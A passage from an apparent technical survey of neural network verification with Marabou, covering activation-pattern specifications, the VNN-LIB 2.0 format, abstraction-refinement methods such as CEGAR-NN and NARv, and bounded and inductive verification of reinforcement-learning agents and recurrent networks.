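### Activation patterns that imply a class

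Robustness queries usually cover a small box around a known image. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out that new images often fall outside all such boxes. They instead describe a class by its neural activation pattern, a set of ReLUs that are nearly always active, or nearly always inactive, for images of that class.

To find the pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the training images of that digit through the network. They include a ReLU in the pattern if it is in the same phase for at least a fraction δ of those images. A lower δ lets more ReLUs into the pattern, so fewer images match it. The table shows their counts on the 10,000 MNIST test images, summed over the ten digits.

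| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

These counts cover only the test images. A solver can check every possible input, and Geng and colleagues propose three properties for it to verify:

- No input matches the patterns of two different classes.
- The network assigns every input that matches a class's pattern to that class.
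- The network does so for every matching input within a given distance of a known image.

In Marabou, these patterns are simply bounds, like those a case split sets, so the query starts with many ReLUs already fixed.

Geng and colleagues report that their verified patterns cover up to 84% of the MNIST test images, compared with 0% for boxes around the training images. On CIFAR10, adding a pattern let them verify distances ten times larger. This proof covers only inputs that follow the pattern, so the network may not be robust to every change of that size.

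The patterns also come from the network itself, so they can include its mistakes. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1. The proof guarantees only that the network will classify such an image as a 1, which may be wrong.

### Changes produced by a generative model

Simple changes to an image can be written directly as linear constraints. Uniform haze, for example, mixes every pixel with a fog colour c in the same proportion t, so a pixel with value p becomes p + t(c − p). Since p and c are fixed, t is the only unknown, however many pixels the image has.

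No such formula exists for a change from summer to winter, but a generative model can learn to produce one from examples. The user loads the generator and the classifier into one query and makes the generator's output the classifier's input. Constraints on the generator's inputs limit how strong the change can be, and Marabou checks whether the classifier's answer can change within those limits. An unsat result proves that the answer stays the same for every image the generator can produce within them. If the generator's snow doesn't look like real snow, the proof gives little assurance about winter driving.

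### Minimal changes and pruning

Marabou can also search for new weights. The user fixes the input and treats some weights as variables. If the small network above receives the input (0.5, −0.5), its hidden outputs are 0 and 1 and its final outputs are 1 and 3. Suppose the first output should be at least as large as the second. If each output weight can change by at most d, the largest possible first output is 1 + d and the smallest possible second output is 3 − d. The query is therefore sat for d = 1 and unsat for any smaller d, so 1 is the smallest sufficient change.

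This is a linear problem because only the last layer changes. If weights in two successive layers could both change, the query would contain products of unknowns, which Marabou can only relax. The repair is proven only for the chosen input, and the new weights could cause errors on other inputs.

Pruning removes neurons to reduce the computation a network needs. A solver can use the earlier query with two networks to check that pruning changes the output by no more than a given amount. The Marabou 2.0 paper says that pruning algorithms have used Marabou in this way. It gives no figures for pruning, minimal changes or generative models, so it doesn't show how large a network these methods can handle.

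### From feet to normalised numbers

Engineers state requirements in physical units, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers. If a network's input x1 is (D − 20,000)/60,000 for a distance of D feet, then "at least 56,000 feet away" becomes x1 ≥ 0.6. If this conversion is wrong, Marabou can prove a different property from the one the engineers intended.

This mismatch is called the embedding gap, and Vehicle is a language designed to close it. Users write the property in the terms of the original problem, along with the conversion, and Vehicle translates it into queries for a verifier, which is Marabou by default. The result can then support a proof about the whole system in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Theorem provers can reason about an aircraft's movement, which network verifiers cannot, but they need a verifier to handle large networks. Wu and colleagues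 say that Vehicle's developers chose Marabou because its input language was richer and more flexible than those of other verifiers.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Most verifiers read properties in a common format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, each of which could be an array of numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that users who needed several networks had to merge them into one ONNX file first. The solver then could not share bounds between copies of the same network, and it verified the merged file rather than the one in use.

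Benchmark designers had to make similar changes. One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. To express this in the old format, the designers added a connection that carried the input through to the output.

Version 2.0 can express the small queries above directly. For example, the constraint that the first output is at most half the second is `(assert (<= Y[0] (* 0.5 Y[1])))`. Users can also name hidden neurons and declare several networks. They can state that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues say that this information lets solvers share bounds and become drastically more efficient, but their paper does not test this experimentally.

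All 24 regular benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the format. Four extended benchmarks, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, came only in version 2.0. One of these tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output (or never raises it). This test requires two copies of the same network. PyRAT, the verifier that came third, gained support for multiple networks that year. Such support is still optional, because a solver can declare that it accepts only one network per query.

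Marabou is therefore no longer special in accepting several networks or constraints on hidden neurons. It still has an advantage when there is no suitable ONNX file. In VNN-LIB 2.0, every variable must belong to a declared network, and the constraints between variables can use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". Marabou users can create any variables and connect them with any supported function, which is how researchers encoded quantised networks. To search for new weights in VNN-LIB, a user would first have to build a network file that takes those weights as inputs.

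Unlike Marabou's own interface, VNN-LIB 2.0 also formally defines what each query means, including whether the solver should treat the network's numbers as real numbers or floating-point numbers. Isac's July 2026 tutorial mentions VNN-LIB 2.0 only as an update in progress. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in that year's competition, so it has no results there on the four new benchmarks.

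## Can a smaller network be verified in place of the original?

Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so giving the solver a smaller network can make a hard query easier. An unsat answer for the smaller network is only useful if every input that violates the property on the original also violates it on the smaller one. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, guarantee this by merging neurons so that the network's output can increase but never decrease. Later papers call the method CEGAR-NN, after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older formal verification technique.

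The method needs a network with a single output y and a query of the form "y is above c". Other queries can take this form once the user adds a few neurons. For example, y2 is larger than at least one of y1 and y3 exactly when ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is above 0.

### Merging two neurons

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1:

- a = ReLU(2x1 − x2)
- b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
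- y = 3a + b

To merge a and b, the method gives the new neuron the larger of their two weights from each input, and the sum of their outgoing weights. The larger weights are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, and the outgoing weights add up to 4, so the abstract network is

- y′ = 4 · ReLU(2x1 + x2)

Since the inputs are never negative, the new neuron's value is at least as large as both a and b. Four times that value is therefore at least 3a + b, so y′ is never below y.

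Suppose the query is whether y can be above 13. The abstract network's output is at most 12, so the query is unsat for the abstract network and therefore for the original. If the query is whether y can be above 8, it is sat for the abstract network, for instance at (1, 1), where y′ is 12. But the original network's output there is only 5, so this counterexample is spurious, and the method must undo the merge and try again. The answer is then unsat, because the original network's largest output is 7, at (1, 0).

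The argument fails if inputs can be negative. At x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, the original output is 3 and the abstract output is 0. Elboher and colleagues rely on the fact that neurons after the first hidden layer receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative. For the first hidden layer, one can shift each input so that its lower bound is 0 and adjust the biases to match.

### Which neurons can merge

In the example, raising either hidden neuron raises the output. In a deeper network, one neuron may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. CEGAR-NN therefore splits such neurons into copies before merging anything. Each copy keeps all the incoming connections but only some of the outgoing ones, so that it fits one of four classes. The classes combine two properties:

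- The neuron's outgoing weights are all positive, or all negative.
- Raising the neuron raises the output (an "inc" neuron), or lowers it (a "dec" neuron).

The method works backwards from the output, which counts as inc. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons, and 4 to a dec neuron. The method replaces it with three copies, one for each connection. The copy with weight 2 is positive and inc, the one with −1 is negative and dec, and the one with 4 is positive and dec. Each copy computes the same value as the original neuron, so the network's output doesn't change.

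The method can merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and class. For dec neurons, it takes the smaller incoming weights instead of the larger ones, because lowering their values raises the output.

Splitting can make the network up to four times as large before merging begins. An ACAS Xu network, for example, can grow from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200. Merging every possible pair then leaves at most four neurons in each layer, or at most 24 across the six hidden layers.

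### The refinement loop

After splitting the neurons into classes, CEGAR-NN works as follows:

- Merge neurons to produce an abstract network.
- Run the solver on it. If the answer is unsat, return unsat.
- If the answer is sat, run the original network on the input the solver found. If that input violates the property there too, return sat.
- Otherwise, take one or more neurons back out of their merged groups and run the solver again.

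Elboher and colleagues tried two ways of building the first abstract network. One merges neurons until no pairs are left to merge. The other starts with the neurons whose incoming weights are most alike, measured by the largest difference in weight between each pair. After each merge, it tests the abstract network on sample inputs and stops if any of them violates the property.

In one example, merging three neurons of the same class gives a neuron with weights 4 and −1. Suppose the solver returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0), at which the merged neuron has the value 4. To decide which neuron to restore, the method multiplies, for each neuron, the largest change in its weights by the change in its value.

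| Neuron | Weights from x1 and x2 | Largest weight change | Value at (1, 0) | Change in value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1, −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| v2 | 4, −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 | 2, −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The method restores v1, while v2 and v3 stay merged. With the same weights, the second approach would have merged v1 and v3 first, because their weights differ by at most 1, compared with 2 for v2 and v3 and 3 for v1 and v2.

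The loop always ends if the underlying solver is complete. CEGAR-NN merges neurons only at the start, and every later round restores at least one, so after finitely many rounds no merged neurons are left. The network then computes the same output as the original, so no counterexample can be spurious. In the worst case, the solver answers a long series of useless queries and then one on a network up to four times the original size.

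### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging, using a 20-hour limit per query. They tested two safety properties on each of the 45 networks, and robustness within a distance of 0.1 around 20 points per network. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved, and the sizes include the ten input and output neurons.

| | Two safety properties | Robustness |
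|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Original network size | 310 | 310 |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 | 104.4 |

Merging helped most on the safety properties, which were hard for Marabou alone. With merging, Marabou solved 23 more queries, and the median time fell from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. The final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals, but Elboher and colleagues suggest they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

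On the robustness queries, merging saved about 15 seconds on a typical query, but it solved 88 fewer than plain Marabou and none that plain Marabou had missed. The test points probably favoured merging, because at each of them the network scored one advisory much better than the next best. A coarse abstract network can often prove such a property, but if it can't, the loop may run out of time refining the network. The times include only the solver's work, not the time spent choosing merges. Elboher and colleagues found that time negligible compared with the queries, but this is less certain when a typical query takes 0.026 seconds.

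### Carrying conflict clauses into the refined network

Each round of the loop starts the solver from scratch, even though the new network differs from the last one by only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) lets the solver keep some of what it has learned from one round to the next. This resembles the clause reuse of Elsaleh and colleagues, except that here the network changes between queries.

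Suppose the solver finds no violation with a merged inc neuron active, and the next refinement splits that neuron into v1 and v2. The solver can then record the conflict clause "v1 and v2 are not both active". Any violation on the refined network is also a violation on the more abstract one, where the merged neuron's weighted sum is at least as large as that of v1 or v2. If either were active in a violation, the merged neuron would be active too, which the solver has ruled out. The method could therefore record the stronger clause "neither v1 nor v2 is active".

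If the failure depended on other case splits, the solver can use the clause only when two conditions hold. It must have made the same splits in both searches for neurons in the same and earlier layers, and it must have made every inc neuron active and every dec neuron inactive in all later layers. These conditions ensure that the two branches match, but the solver may rarely meet them before it is deep in the search.

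In tests on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reusing clauses reduced time-outs from 125 to 102. It solved 28 queries that the earlier version missed, but failed on five that the earlier version had solved. Searches were already short, averaging 7.2 states without reuse and 5.6 with it, so reuse could save little. The extra bookkeeping took 82 seconds of an average 885-second run. Clause reuse also requires changes inside the solver, whereas the original framework works with any complete solver.

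### Tightening the property as well

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) introduced CEGARETTE, a method that changes the query's threshold to try to avoid spurious counterexamples. Merging often raises the output by at least a fixed amount d, so a query for y above c on the original network can become a query for y′ above c + d on the abstract one.

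To find d, CEGARETTE computes a lower bound L on the abstract output and an upper bound U on the original output. It sets d to L − U, or to 0 if that is negative. In the small example, if both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, interval arithmetic gives L = 10.8 and U = 5.3, so d is 5.5. The query for y above 8 becomes one for y′ above 13.5, which is unsat because y′ is at most 12. With the threshold left at 8, the abstract network would have produced a spurious counterexample. Over the full input range from 0 to 1, L is 0, so d is 0 and the threshold stays at 8.

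However, in this example the bound U = 5.3 already proves that y is never above 8, without any abstract network. This is true whenever the tightening helps:

- If U is at most c, the bound on the original network settles the query by itself.
- If U is greater than c and d is positive, the new threshold c + L − U is below L. Every permitted input then violates the abstract query, so the solver learns nothing from it.

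Tightening therefore lets the published method prove only what its own bounds on the original network have already proved. A bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs at the same input would not have this limitation.

CEGARETTE nevertheless did much better than CEGAR-NN in the experiments. The time limit was two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for the digit classifiers. For each method, the last column shows how many of the queries solved by both took it fewer refinement steps than the other.

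| Networks | Queries | Solved by CEGAR-NN | Solved by CEGARETTE | Fewer steps, CEGAR-NN / CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 900 | 397 | 851 | 73 / 2 |
| Digits, 5 layers, 144 neurons | 664 | 396 | 576 | 1 / 283 |
| Digits, 6 layers, 320 neurons | 946 | 230 | 718 | 0 / 133 |
| Digits, 15 layers, 224 neurons | 696 | 595 | 529 | 6 / 51 |
| Total | 3,206 | 1,618 | 2,674 | 80 / 469 |

Cohen and colleagues credit the 65% increase in solved queries to fewer spurious counterexamples. That explanation fits the results on the digit classifiers, but on ACAS Xu CEGARETTE rarely needed fewer refinement steps. It is also unclear why the baseline, the original merging method, solved almost twice as many ACAS Xu robustness queries in the residual reasoning study (784 of 900 within two hours) as in Cohen and colleagues' study, since both took their 20 robustness properties from the 2019 paper.

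Bound propagation on the original network may have been enough to prove many of the additional queries. Plain Marabou runs this kind of analysis before it searches, so it would answer those queries almost immediately. Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE only with CEGAR-NN, so their results don't establish whether CEGARETTE is better than not merging at all.

### Freezing neurons instead of merging them

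Merging loses the most precision when the weights in a group vary widely. In the small example, x2 lowers a and raises b, but the merged neuron keeps only the positive weight. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds a second way to remove a neuron, called freezing, which is used in the tool NARv. Freezing replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound, or a dec neuron with its lower bound, and adds the resulting constant to the biases of the next layer.

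Freezing b at its upper bound of 2 gives y′ = 3 · ReLU(2x1 − x2) + 2. This never exceeds 8, so it proves the property that merging could not, and no refinement is needed. The maximum is 7 in the original network, 8 after freezing and 12 after merging.

NARv estimates how much precision each operation would lose and picks the one that loses less. It takes the midpoint of a neuron's bounds as the neuron's typical value, which is 1 for both a and b. Freezing b changes its value from 1 to 2, so the estimated loss is 1. For merging, NARv multiplies each neuron's typical value by the relative change in its incoming weights and adds the results. Merging changes a's weights by 2 out of a total of 3 and b's by 1 out of 2, so the estimated loss is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, and NARv freezes b instead.

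Liu and colleagues also reduce the initial growth from a factor of four to a factor of two by splitting neurons only into inc and dec. They don't need to separate positive from negative outgoing weights, because an inc neuron's weights are already positive towards every inc neuron and negative towards every dec neuron.

NARv must restore neurons in a suitable order, because merges in neighbouring layers affect each other. Suppose inc neurons v1 and v2 feed into inc neurons v3 and v4, with weight 1 from v1 to v3 and from v2 to v4, and weight 0 on the other two connections. Merging v3 and v4 first gives v1 and v2 each a weight of 1 to the new neuron, and merging v1 and v2 then adds these weights to give 2. Merging v1 and v2 first gives the new neuron a weight of 1 to both v3 and v4, and merging v3 and v4 then keeps the larger weight, which is 1. Undoing merges in the wrong order can produce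 a network that lacks some of the original's violations. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

The next table shows how many robustness queries Marabou and Planet solved within ten hours, with and without NARv.

| Network | Queries | Marabou | Marabou with NARv | Planet | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 100 | 69 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
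| Colour images, 6 layers of 100 | 48 | 16 | 34 | 1 | 21 |

NARv helped most on hard queries. On the digit network at the largest distance, it cut Marabou's average time from 28,465 to 8,057 seconds, counting time-outs as ten hours. At the smallest distance, it took 100 seconds, compared with 60 for Marabou alone. The choice of solver mattered at least as much on this network, since Planet solved every query without abstraction and averaged at most 1,276 seconds at every distance.

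Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu, using Marabou as the solver and a one-hour limit. They used 900 queries at each distance. The sizes are average numbers of hidden neurons in the final abstract networks. The original networks have 300.

| Distance | Solved: CEGAR-NN, all merges first | Solved: CEGAR-NN, sample inputs | Solved: NARv | Final sizes, in the same order |
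|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 892 | 888 | 828, 860, 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 815 | 881 | 824, 882, 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 497 | 893 | 784, 887, 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 327 | 886 | 684, 884, 229 |

CEGAR-NN's final networks were two to three times larger than the originals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the initial fourfold growth, which refinement largely restored. In the 2019 tests, merging as much as possible at the start was nearly always faster than stopping the merging early with the help of sample inputs, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, stopping early solved more queries at every distance.

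Liu and colleagues found that NARv outperformed CEGAR-NN on the ACAS Xu networks, but they did not include plain Marabou in the comparison, so their results don't show that NARv would beat it. In the 2019 tests, plain Marabou solved 893 of 900 robustness queries at a distance of 0.1, though it had 20 hours for each.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-ABS, a tool that simplifies convolutional networks by removing connections instead of merging neurons. The simplified network preserves every violation of the original, and the tool restores connections if the simplified problem is too imprecise. CNN-ABS reduced the running time of an existing verifier by 15.7% on average, a modest gain compared with those on the hardest fully connected networks.

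These experiments all predate the 2024 paper on Marabou 2.0. Better bounds and local search have since made the solver much faster on full networks, so merging may now save less time.

### Proofs for an abstract network

The program that merges the neurons could contain a mistake, so proving that the abstract network satisfies a property is not enough to prove that the original does. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first shows that if the query is unsat for the abstract network, it is also unsat for the original. The second shows that the abstract query is unsat, using Marabou's existing proofs, which are built from Farkas certificates.

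Their design uses the abstraction method of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that can verify neural networks. CORA removes a group of neurons with similar bounds and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer's biases. In the small example, b lies between 0 and 2, so removing it leaves an output anywhere from 3a to 3a + 2. This again rules out y above 8. Because CORA keeps both ends of the range, the method doesn't depend on whether raising a neuron raises the output, so neurons don't have to be split into classes.

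Marabou can express such a range as two inequalities, here y ≥ 3a and y ≤ 3a + 2. A separate program checks the abstraction layer by layer, confirming that each range covers everything the removed neurons could contribute. It can use exact arithmetic because it only has to check one abstract network, not search for one.

The proposed loop generates both parts of the proof only once the answer is unsat, so it can use any verifier for the earlier refinement queries. Elboher and colleagues expect these proofs to be much smaller than proofs for the full network, since the abstract query should have fewer neurons and need fewer splits. As of 2025, they had not implemented the method or measured the size of its proofs.

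## How are agents and recurrent networks verified over many steps?

Most of the queries so far concern a single decision, but a controller runs its network repeatedly. Each decision changes the next situation, so a series of decisions that each look harmless can end in a collision or continue forever without reaching the goal. To check such a series, researchers put several copies of the network into one query and add constraints that describe how the environment responds.

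The controllers in these studies are agents trained with rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). The network's input is the agent's current state, such as a robot's sensor readings, and its output determines the next action.

### One copy of the network per step

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, and a network with one ReLU decides how far it moves forward in each step: v = ReLU(0.5d − 0.5). The robot starts between 2 and 5 metres from the wall and must never be less than 1 metre away. To search for a violation in the first three states, the query contains:

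- Start: 2 ≤ d1 ≤ 5
- Agent: v1 = ReLU(0.5d1 − 0.5) and v2 = ReLU(0.5d2 − 0.5)
- Environment: d2 = d1 − v1 and d3 = d2 − v2
- Bad event: d1 < 1, d2 < 1 or d3 < 1

The answer is unsat because a robot that starts at 2 metres moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25, and one that starts further away stays further away. If the bad event could also involve the last action, the query would need a third copy of the network, so a query over k states generally has k copies.

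The environment constraints can allow a range of next states. On a slippery floor, the robot might move up to 10% further than intended, so d1 − d2 can be anything from v1 to 1.1v1. The answer is still unsat, and it now covers every combination of slips. If the constraints also allow moves that could never happen, an unsat answer still holds, but a sat answer may be spurious, as with an abstract network.

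Leaving a possible move out of the query is more dangerous. On ice, the robot might slide two and a half times as far as intended and go from 2 metres to 0.75 metres in one step. It would then break the rule, even though the unsat answer would still be correct for the constraints in the query.

This method is called bounded model checking. An unsat answer for k states proves that no violation occurs within the first k states, but one could still occur in the next. Users therefore start with a small k and raise it as time allows.

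### Expressing a loop

Keeping away from the wall is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot reaches a charger half a metre from the wall. A run that simply stops after k steps can't violate this, because the robot might still have arrived later. But a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat forever. The solver therefore looks for states x1, …, xk that meet three conditions:

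- x1 is a permitted start, and each state can follow the one before it.
- None of the states is good.
- xk = xi for some earlier state xi.

In the example, the robot stops moving when it is 1 metre from the wall. If it can start there, the query is satisfiable with d1 = d2 = 1.

If the agent has to start between 2 and 5 metres away, each step halves its distance to the 1-metre point, so it keeps getting closer to that point without arriving. It therefore never reaches the charger and never repeats a state. The loop query is unsat for every k, even though the property is false. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues acknowledge in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that bounded checks cannot detect such violations.

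A state that includes a countdown never repeats. So for a video player that counts the segments left to download, Eliyahu and colleagues ask whether the agent can make poor choices throughout a fixed number of steps.

### Three networked systems

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily, the first tool for such queries, in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). Verily and its successor whiRL, which Eliyahu and colleagues developed, both use Marabou as their solver. Both groups studied agents that manage computer networks and data centres. These agents have small neural networks and a few meaningful inputs, such as the share of data packets lost, so engineers can state properties about them directly.

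Kazak and colleagues used Verily to check Custard, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They asked whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could stay forever at a rate below the link's capacity. They used Marabou to search for a state in which Custard keeps its rate and then observes the same state again, and found in about a minute that none exists. This rules out a constant rate below capacity, but not a loop in which the rate rises and falls.

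Pensieve, an agent that picks the resolution of the next video segment, did worse. It sometimes failed to pick the highest resolution when only the last segment remained to be downloaded, the buffer was well filled and all recent downloads had been fast. In 55 of these violations it picked the lowest. Marabou could not yet express the constraint that download time multiplied by download speed equals segment size, so Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries with different fixed download times. These took 100 minutes and did not check the times in between.

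Eliyahu and colleagues later pointed out that these first results cover only the shortest runs and loops, so they amount to ordinary queries about one decision. They used whiRL to check longer runs of Pensieve and of Aurora, which controls sending rates. They also tested DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster. The table shows some of the properties, with the number of steps k in each query.

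| Agent | Property | k | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually changes its rate | up to 10 | none found |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | 2 | found |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, it lowers its rate at once | 1 | found |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, it eventually lowers its rate | up to 8 | none found |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, it eventually leaves the lowest resolution | 2 to 8 | found for every k |
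| Pensieve | With slow downloads, it eventually picks the lowest resolution | 2 to 8 | none found |
| DeepRM | With all resources in use, it waits | 1 | found |

Pensieve learned to avoid high resolutions on a slow connection but not to take advantage of a fast one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the cause is its reward, which heavily penalises pauses in the video. They also ran the checks during training. After the first of seven training episodes, Aurora already had the properties it would keep, and the others never held.

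Aurora's state records its last ten steps, with three measurements for each. This helps the solver because successive states must agree on the nine steps they share. A loop of length two must therefore alternate between two sets of measurements, which leaves six free numbers instead of 30.

Even so, solving time rose steeply with k. Each copy of Aurora's network adds 48 ReLUs, so eight copies have 384, more than an ACAS Xu network. For the property about eventually lowering the rate, queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, and hours at k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10, they timed out after 24 hours.

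All these results are for modified versions of the systems. Marabou didn't support the original activation function of Custard and Aurora, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and retrained the networks. Pensieve and DeepRM normally choose actions at random according to probabilities, but Eliyahu and colleagues had them always take the most probable action. Some of the deployed systems also have hand-written rules that override the network, so the network may violate a property that the whole system satisfies.

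### Robots that turn left and right forever

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used loop queries to choose between agents. They trained 780 networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. It receives seven laser distance readings and the angle and distance to the target, then chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. All 780 reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, so success rates were no help in choosing between them.

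The solver first looked for collisions. Only a forward move can cause one, because turning doesn't change the robot's position. A violation occurs when the readings show an obstacle ahead or slightly to one side, and at least one free direction, but the network still outputs a forward move. Checking for this needs only one copy of the network.

A loop involves at least two steps. If the robot turns right and the network responds to the new readings by turning left, the robot is back in its original position with its original readings. Since the network always gives the same output for the same input, the robot will turn right again and repeat the cycle without ever reaching the target.

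Such loops can depend on small details. In one simulation, the robot was caught in a loop, but it reached the target when an obstacle was added 30 degrees to its left. Random test runs can easily miss the exact arrangement that causes a loop.

Amir and colleagues rejected networks in which the solver found such faults, and also looked for overly cautious ones that take unnecessary detours. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the flagged networks behaved badly. The researchers also report that the solver outperformed gradient attacks, which search for violations by following the network's slope.

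### Proofs for runs of any length

To prove that the first robot never comes too close to the wall, the solver doesn't need a copy of the network for every step. It can ask whether any single step leads from a distance of at least 1 metre to a smaller one:

- d ≥ 1, v = ReLU(0.5d − 0.5), d′ = d − v and d′ < 1

This is unsat, because d′ = 0.5d + 0.5, which is at least 1 whenever d is. The robot starts at least 2 metres away, so it stays at least 1 metre away forever. A condition such as d ≥ 1 is called an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it excludes the bad event.

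Often a single step doesn't preserve the property, because some safe state that the agent could never reach leads to a bad one. The solver can then use k-induction, which assumes k safe states in a row instead of one. It looks for such a sequence followed by a bad state, starting from any state. If this query is unsat, and bounded checking has found no violation in the first k states, the property always holds, because the first bad state in any run would have to follow k safe ones.

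For liveness, the solver searches for k successive states that are not good, again starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, a good state occurs at least once in every k steps. This also rules out liveness violations in endless runs without loops, which bounded checking misses.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between bounded checking, which can find violations, and k-induction, which can prove there are none. It raises k when both fail.

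Under heavy packet loss, Aurora sometimes keeps its rate for a step, as the table shows, but whiRL 2.0 proved that it can't go five steps in a row without lowering it. The query took about four and a half hours. This proof also rules out the loops of nine and ten steps on which the earlier tool ran out of time, because any such loop would include five steps in a row without a rate cut.

The second liveness result is harder to accept. The same paper reports a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions, and reports using the earlier study's formulation of the property. But the earlier study found a loop in which the rate never rises. Repeating that loop gives arbitrarily long runs of bad states, so the two results can't both be right if they concern the same network and formulation.

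Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, offer a concise scripting language for multi-step properties, so users don't have to program each query by hand. Their tool, Reinfier, passes the query to Marabou or another verifier and can search for the value at which the verification result changes. They use the distance between that value and the required value to adjust the agent's rewards during training.

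For Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 proved a property about slow downloads with k = 1. The queries assume that the last eight downloads took equally long, and they test only download times from 4 to 15 seconds at 0.1-second intervals. They show only that the highest resolution is never Pensieve's first choice.

For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues let the cluster's load take any value and filled the queue with five identical jobs. They proved that the network always ranked starting job 2 above waiting, even with no resources free, so the violations in the earlier study were its normal behaviour. But such a proof applies to only one set of weights. Kazak and colleagues had tested the network released by DeepRM's developers and found it could wait when half the resources were free and five small jobs were queued.

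The tool can also search for a limit instead of checking a given one. Aurora may lower its rate in excellent conditions, and a binary search took seconds to find a bound on how much the rate can drop in one step. A similar search showed that copies of Aurora with similar training rewards behaved differently outside the training data. Some failed to slow down only if past packet loss had varied by a factor of at least two, while for others the absolute level of loss mattered.

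### Certificates

An invariant can also be expressed as a function, called a barrier certificate. This function V of the state is at most 0 in every starting state, is above 0 in every bad state, and never goes from at most 0 to above 0 in one step. For the robot, V = 1 − d meets these conditions.

A Lyapunov function does the same for liveness. It is never negative, and it falls by at least a fixed amount in every step until the agent reaches its goal. Suppose the robot's goal is to get within 1.1 metres of the wall. The function d − 1 is at most 4 at the start, and it falls by more than 0.05 per step as long as d is above 1.1, so the robot arrives within 80 steps. The robot needs at most six steps, but the bound is loose because it is derived from one step at a time.

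For a real agent, a second network can serve as the certificate. The solver then needs one copy of the agent's network and two of the certificate, one for the state before a step and one for the state after it, however long the run is. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies certificates that combine Lyapunov and barrier functions to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Marabou can check the certificate's conditions exactly if the environment's behaviour is piecewise linear. Many physical systems aren't piecewise linear, so verifying them requires an approximation of their equations that covers every movement the real system can make.

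### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the successive moments of a voice recording, and carries values from one step to the next in memory units. The smallest example has one memory value h, which starts at h0 = 0:

- ht = ReLU(xt + ht−1), where each input xt is at most 1

Suppose the query is whether h can exceed 100 within 100 steps. The direct method, called unrolling, makes one copy of the network per step and connects each copy's memory to the next copy. This gives an ordinary network with 100 ReLUs, or 1,000 ReLUs if the query covers 1,000 steps.

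An invariant avoids the copies. Since h can grow by at most 1 per step, a natural candidate is ht ≤ t. It holds at the start, where h0 = 0, and one query checks that every step preserves it:

- 1 ≤ t ≤ 100
- 0 ≤ ht−1 ≤ t − 1 and xt ≤ 1
- ht = ReLU(xt + ht−1)
- ht > t

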